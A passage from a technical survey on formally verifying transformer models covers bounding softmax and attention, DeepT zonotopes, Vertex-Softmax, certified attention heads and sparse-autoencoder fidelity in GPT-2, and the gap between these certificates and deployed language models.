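Linear bound propagation encloses a product between planes instead. In the example, x lies in [1, 5] and y in [0, 4]. Since x - 1 and y are never negative, neither is their product, so xy ≥ y. Similarly, (5 - x)(4 - y) ≥ 0 gives xy ≥ 4x + 5y - 20. Any weighted average of these two lower bounds is also sound, so a verifier can tune the weights for each query, much as α,β-CROWN tunes its ReLU slopes. In *Parameterized Abstract Interpretation for Transformer Verification*, Huang, Wei and colleagues propose two families of linear bounds with adjustable parameters for the inner products in attention.

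### Enclosing softmax

A verifier can build softmax from exponentials, a sum and a reciprocal, and enclose each nonlinear step with a line and an error term. It helps to rewrite the formula first. Dividing the numerator and denominator by exp(a_i) gives

s_i = 1 / Σ_j exp(a_j - a_i).

The scores are now subtracted before any nonlinear operation, so shared noise symbols can cancel. If a₁ = 1 + 2β₁ and a₂ = 2β₁, the difference is always 1, and the weight on token 1 is always about 0.73. A verifier that kept only the ranges [-1, 3] and [-2, 2] could only bound the weight between 0.05 and 0.99.

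The exponential itself causes problems when its input range is wide. For z in [-3, 3], the chord has slope 3.3, and the lower line with that slope falls to -10.7 at z = -3, even though exponentials are always positive. The resulting range includes zero, so its reciprocal has no finite bounds. To keep the lower line positive on [l, u], the slope has to be less than exp(l + 1), which is 0.14 here. This raises the error from ±5.4 to about ±9.6 and discards most of the connection to the input. There was a similar choice for tanh earlier, between a precise slope and a realistic output range.

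Softmax weights also add up to 1, a constraint that separate bounds on each weight don't enforce. Suppose three weights lie in [0.45, 0.7], [0.2, 0.5] and [0.2, 0.4]. These intervals alone allow the second weight to exceed the first. With the sum constraint, the second weight is at most 1 − 0.45 − 0.2 = 0.35, so the first exceeds it by at least 0.1.

Layer normalization is another obstacle. It shifts and rescales a token's vector so that its n entries have mean 0 and mean square 1, which involves dividing by an uncertain standard deviation. These constraints also limit the size of each normalized entry, however large the enclosure has grown. If one entry is z, the others sum to -z, so their squares sum to at least z²/(n - 1). All the squares together sum to n, so |z| ≤ √(n - 1), which is about 27.7 when n = 768. Entries are typically around 1, though, so this bound provides very little information.

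### Multi-norm zonotopes

The best-known zonotope verifier for transformers is DeepT, which Bonaert, Dimitrov, Baader and Vechev introduced in 2021 in *Fast and Precise Certification of Transformers*. Its sets are multi-norm zonotopes:

{c + Aφ + Gβ : ‖φ‖_p ≤ 1, every entry of β in [-1, 1]}.

This is the Minkowski sum of an ordinary zonotope and a linear image of an ℓp ball. The ball holds the adversary's perturbation, and the errors from the nonlinear steps go into β. Because support functions add up under Minkowski sums, the exact range in direction w is still easy to compute:

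w·c ± (‖Aᵀw‖_q + ‖Gᵀw‖₁),

where q = 2 if p = 2, and q = ∞ (the largest absolute entry) if p = 1.

The verifier therefore no longer has to enclose an ℓ1 or ℓ2 ball in a box, and it computes exact ranges for the neurons of the first affine layer. The advantage shrinks in later layers as more of the set comes from the errors in β.

Bonaert and colleagues tested DeepT on sentiment classifiers with up to 12 transformer layers. When one word's embedding could move within an ℓp ball, DeepT's average certified radius was up to 28 times that of the best earlier method, which used linear bounds. They also certified long sentences in which every word could change to a synonym. Checking all the combinations would have taken 100 to 1,000 times as long.

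### The best possible bound from score ranges

Most softmax enclosures bound the weights first and then bound their effect on the network's output. *Vertex-Softmax* (Rezazadeh and Gholami Davoodi, 2026) combines the two steps. The problem is to find the smallest possible value of Σ c_j s_j when each score is known only to lie in some interval, where the s_j are the softmax weights and the c_j are fixed numbers from the later layers.

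If all scores but one are held fixed, this sum can only rise or only fall as the remaining score increases, so each score can move to one end of its interval without making the sum larger. That leaves 2^K combinations for K tokens. Minimizing the sum means giving as much weight as possible to the tokens with the smallest c_j. If the tokens are sorted by increasing c_j, the solution therefore uses the highest scores up to some cut-off and the lowest scores after it. The verifier only has to try the K + 1 possible cut-offs and take the minimum.

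Let c = (0, 1, 2) and let every exp(a_j) lie between 1 and 2. The four cut-offs give 1, 0.75, 0.8 and 1, so the exact minimum is 0.75. Each weight lies between 0.2 and 0.5. Bounding the weights separately gives a lower bound of 0.6, and adding the constraint that they sum to 1 raises it to 0.7.

Rezazadeh and Gholami Davoodi combined this step with CROWN and tested it on small attention models for images, with an ℓ∞ perturbation of each pixel. The MNIST percentages are out of correctly classified images, while the percentages for Fashion-MNIST, a set of clothing pictures, are out of all test images.

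| Task | ε | CROWN | With the exact softmax bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0 or 1, 16 tokens | 0.03 | 20.3% | 77.8% |
| MNIST, 0 or 1, 49 tokens | 0.03 | 46.5% | 92.5% |
| MNIST, ten digits, 16 tokens | 0.02 | 3.3% | 12.9% |
| MNIST, ten digits, 16 tokens | 0.03 | 0.1% | 1.2% |
| Fashion-MNIST, attention block with MLP | 0.02 | 5.6% | 14.0% |

On selected small models, the method was competitive with α-CROWN and ran 30 to 100 times as fast. But the ten-digit results are poor for such an easy task, and a better softmax step could not improve them without more information. Rezazadeh and Gholami Davoodi prove that no sound method can do better using only the c_j and the score intervals. Any further gain requires information about how the scores vary together or with the values, which a zonotope keeps. In the example where a₁ - a₂ is always 1, the optimal bound from intervals is still 0.05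 to 0.99.

*Precise Verification of Transformers through ReLU-Catalyzed Abstraction Refinement* (2026) and *Conic Certification of Transformer Attention* (2026) are two other attempts to verify transformers more precisely.

### Which token does a head attend to?

A verifier can answer some questions about attention without bounding softmax. Softmax preserves order, so the token with the highest score also gets the highest weight. To prove that a head always attends most to a particular token, the verifier only has to show that this token's score always exceeds every other score.

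Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability*, do this with constrained polynomial zonotopes, which keep products of noise symbols instead of replacing them with errors. Let the query be x = 3 + β₁ + β₂ from before, and let two tokens have the keys 2 + β₁ - β₂ and 1 + β₁ - β₂. Ordinary zonotopes enclose the two scores as

6 + 5β₁ - β₂ + β₃ and 3 + 4β₁ - 2β₂ + β₄.

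Their difference is 3 + β₁ + β₂ + β₃ - β₄, which ranges over [-1, 7] and proves nothing. With polynomial zonotopes, both scores contain the same term β₁² - β₂², so it cancels. The difference is 3 + β₁ + β₂, with range [1, 5], and the first token always wins. (In this example, subtracting the keys before multiplying would work too.)

On a small synthetic transformer, their bound certified every first-layer query that sampling and attacks had failed to refute, at all six perturbation sizes. CROWN certified 28 percentage points fewer on average.

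They then examined the first layer of GPT-2, where earlier interpretability research had identified two heads, 0.1 and 0.10, that look for repeated words. The test used 60 sentences that each contained the same name twice, and let every embedding coordinate vary by up to ε. Head 0.10 provably kept its top token in all 60 sentences at ε = 0.0005 and in 95% of them at ε = 0.001. Head 0.1 provably kept its top token in only one sentence at ε = 0.0005. At ε = 0.002, the certificates failed for both. Two heads with the same label can therefore differ greatly in how robust they can be proven to be.

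These results for the first layer are proofs. In deeper layers, exact multiplication produces too many terms, so Zhang and colleagues approximate all the earlier layers by a single linear function around the original input. They keep the most important columns of its matrix as generators and add an error term for the curvature. The results for deeper layers are not proofs, because they estimate that error from samples and multiply it by a safety factor (2 for GPT-2 from end to end).

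The sampled estimate is not a sound bound like DeepZ's, since the largest error might lie between the samples. Zhang and colleagues also derive a rigorous bound, but using it on a four-layer test model would have meant allowing for an error at least 75 times as large as the sampled estimate. An attack found no counterexamples to the certificates in 450 tests on GPT-2 and BERT-tiny, a very small language model. That is encouraging, but it does not prove that there are none, which is what certification is supposed to do.

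On the 355-million-parameter version of GPT-2, certification succeeded in 41.1% of cases, while sampling and attacks found no counterexample in 90.9%. One sample took about 45 minutes. The input was only eight tokens long, which corresponds to 8,192 columns, and the approximation kept 128 of them.

### Comparing a layer with its interpretable stand-in

Ladner and Althoff's *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* certifies a different part of the model. Neurons in an MLP usually respond to many unrelated things, so interpretability researchers often train a substitute network whose neurons, called features, are easier to label. A sparse autoencoder reproduces the residual stream, while a transcoder reproduces the MLP's output from its input. An auditor might read the active features to judge which concepts the model is representing, but this only makes sense if the substitute behaves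 like the original.

The property to prove is

|MLP(h) - TC(h)| ≤ δ in every coordinate, for every h in a box H,

where TC is the transcoder. For a sparse autoencoder, h itself takes the place of MLP(h). The verifier encloses both networks using the same noise symbols for h and subtracts them, so whatever they have in common cancels. A binary search finds the smallest δ that it can prove, and an attack supplies a lower limit on the true value. The look-ahead described earlier keeps the very wide hidden layer of the stand-in manageable.

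The main results are for GPT-2 with 124 million parameters. Verification took a median of about 1.4 minutes per sample and block on a laptop. Ladner and Althoff also verified stand-ins for four larger models with 1.0 to 2.6 billion parameters. Model size matters less here than in the earlier benchmarks because each certificate covers a single layer.

For the sparse autoencoder in layer 1, the certified δ was below 1 on average. Replacing words with synonyms can move the model's own residual stream by about as much, so this δ is not as small as it sounds. δ grew in later layers, and looser enclosures can't fully explain the growth because the attacks also found larger differences there.

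Ladner and Althoff improved the layer-6 autoencoder by fine-tuning it with a set-based loss, which cut the certified δ by about 90%. The average number of active features also fell by 81%, to 13.9, which should make the features easier to interpret. Low-rank updates, which adjust far fewer parameters than full fine-tuning, also reduced δ.

The verifier could guarantee a place in the top 20 across the whole box for only 2 or 3 of the 20 most active features on the original input. It computes the exact range of each feature over the box and counts a feature as staying in the top 20 if fewer than 20 others can reach its lowest value. This can undercount, because it assumes that all the other features can reach their highest values at the same point, which may not be possible.

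But the undercount is probably not the main problem. Single-synonym attacks on GPT-2's autoencoders reduced the average overlap in the worst layer to the equivalent of 8 or 9 shared features out of 20. When a language model rephrased the whole sentence, the overlap fell to about 2. Ladner and Althoff attribute much of this to GPT-2 itself, which changed its next-token prediction for 21% of the single-synonym replacements. If the model's computation changes, the features of an autoencoder that represents it faithfully should change too.

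### Why layer certificates don't yet compose

Each of these certificates assumes that the layer's input lies in a particular box. Ladner and Althoff build that box from activations they observed when running paraphrases through the model. They haven't proved that the layer's input stays inside the box for every allowed change to the sentence.

To certify the whole model, one would start with a set of embeddings X and choose boxes H₁, H₂, … for the blocks. The verifier then has to prove

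X ⊆ H₁, F₁(H₁) ⊆ H₂, F₂(H₂) ⊆ H₃, …

where F_k is the computation of block k, including attention. If every link holds, so does every layer certificate, for any input in X. The advantage is that no single query has to cover the entire model. Boxes also make the containment checks quick, whereas checking whether one general zonotope contains another is hard.

The links do not hold yet. Ladner and Althoff report that their boxes are somewhat too small, for example by a factor of 5 at layer 6 of GPT-2. Enlarging a box can make its link hold, but the next block then starts from a larger set and produces a larger output. If each of GPT-2's 11 links required a fivefold enlargement and each block's output grew in proportion to its input, the last box would be about 49 million times too wide. Enclosure errors could grow even faster, as they did in the looped networks discussed earlier. The boxes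 also discard the relationships between coordinates at every link.

Propagating X through the model in one piece avoids the boxes, but Ladner and Althoff find that the enclosures often become too loose to be meaningful. Adding a little depth to even a small transformer can sharply reduce the share of inputs that a verifier certifies, as in the fairness experiment by Chen and colleagues.

One option is to spend more time on tighter bounds. Another is to retrain the blocks so that their outputs stay within the boxes, which Ladner and Althoff consider the more realistic scenario for a company that controls its own model. Retraining would also tighten the boxes of later blocks. However, certified training has so far reduced the accuracy of image classifiers, and nobody knows how much capability a language model would lose.

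*From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (2026) argues that limiting how quickly a transformer's output can change forces its attention to spread out, while many tasks require attention to focus sharply on one token. Training with this limit may therefore make a transformer much worse at those tasks.

Duong, Le and Nguyen, who also proposed the CLAD domain, are working towards verifying large GPT models with another abstract domain, ZonoGPT (2026).

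### Sets of embeddings and actual text

Every point in an image's perturbation set is at least roughly an image, but only certain points in a language model's embedding space correspond to tokens. GPT-2 has 50,257 token embeddings in 768 dimensions, and almost every point in a box around one of them corresponds to no token.

At small radii, the box may contain no other word. Zhang and colleagues calculate that ε = 0.001 to 0.002 is 3–7% of the distance to the nearest token swap, so ε would have to be at least 14 times as large to include even that swap. A certificate at these small radii covers no other sentence. It shows that the head is stable under small numerical changes, which may be useful for interpretability, but an adversary who types text can't make those changes.

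An input set built from real synonyms is more relevant. Ladner and Althoff take the convex hull of the embeddings of each word and its synonyms, and allow any combination of points from these hulls. With five synonyms for each of ten words, the set covers 6^10, or about 60 million, sentences.

The convex hull of a word's embedding and one synonym's is a line segment, which needs only one generator. A box around that segment lets all 768 coordinates vary independently. If the two embeddings differ equally in every coordinate and a neuron's weights have equal size and random signs, the box gives the neuron a range typically about 28 times as wide as the segment does. With k synonyms, the hull fits inside a zonotope with k generators, one along each synonym's difference from the original word. Ladner and Althoff's fast method requires boxes, so it can't use these zonotopes.

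Even an exact hull contains points that are not text, such as the point halfway between "good" and "great". If the network gives a wrong output only at such a point, verification fails even though no sentence causes the error. Verification is still sound, and these failures are the tradeoff for not checking 60 million sentences separately. When only one of the ten words can change, there are 50 alternatives, and running the model on all of them gives an exact answer without a verifier.

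Unrestricted text has too many possible inputs to enumerate. *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* points out that the number of token sequences grows exponentially with their length. GPT-2's vocabulary allows 3 × 10^23 sequences of five tokens. The paper recommends restricting verification to sets with a structure that a verifier can exploit, such as the strings that match a formal pattern.

More seriously, the hulls leave out most of what a real adversary would do. Inserting or deleting a word changes the number of tokens and shifts the positions of later ones. Reordering a sentence moves every affected token far outside its hull. Many attacks on chatbots add a carefully chosen string to the prompt, which no set of substitutions covers. A verifier could reserve extra positions and let each take any embedding in the vocabulary, but the resulting set would be so large that current enclosures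 would almost certainly be useless on it.

*NLP verification* (2026) uses the term "embedding gap" for the mismatch between a geometric region and the meaning of the sentences it is supposed to represent. For example, a thesaurus lists eight senses of "culture", and a synonym that fits one sense can be wrong for another. A hull around such replacements can therefore include sentences with different meanings, for which the model should change its answer.

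The output condition is also harder to specify for language models. For a sentiment classifier, C_y is still a set of linear inequalities on the class scores. For a language model that chooses the most likely token, similar inequalities can express that the next token stays the same. If that holds for every token in a reply, the whole reply is fixed. But this is far stricter than necessary, because a good model may word its answer differently when the question changes. People want to know whether some input leads to a dangerous reply, and nobody has expressed that condition as a set of vectors.

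### How far this is from deployed models

The table lists the largest transformers in these studies, and what the verifier actually bounded in each case.

| Model | Parameters | What can vary | What is bounded | Proof? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Competition vision transformers | 76,000 | All pixel values, by 1/255 | Predicted class | Yes |
| GPT-2, first layer | 124 million | All embeddings, by up to 0.002 | Token with the most attention | Yes |
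| GPT-2 medium | 355 million | All embeddings, for eight tokens | Attention across layers | Relies on a sampled error |
| Gemma 2 2B, single layers | 2.6 billion | A box of activations | Gap between a layer and its stand-in | Yes, for that box |

Only the smallest models in the table have certificates that cover the whole network's answer without a sampled error. Competition networks can be larger when few inputs vary. Ladner and colleagues list an image-generation benchmark with convolutional and vision-transformer networks of up to 68 million parameters, where only five inputs can change.

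Companies rarely publish the size of their strongest models. Moonshot AI's Kimi K2, a 2025 model with public weights, has about a trillion parameters, some 8,000 times as many as the smallest GPT-2. Its residual stream has 7,168 numbers per token, compared with 768 in that GPT-2. If its stand-ins were proportionally wider, certifying one would take about 800 times as many steps as certifying one for GPT-2. This would take a lot of computation but is possible on data-centre hardware.

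In most layers, Kimi K2 also sends each token to a few of 384 expert networks. A small change in the input can switch a token to different experts and make the output jump. An enclosure has to cover the outputs of every selection of experts the input set allows, which would make it looser still.
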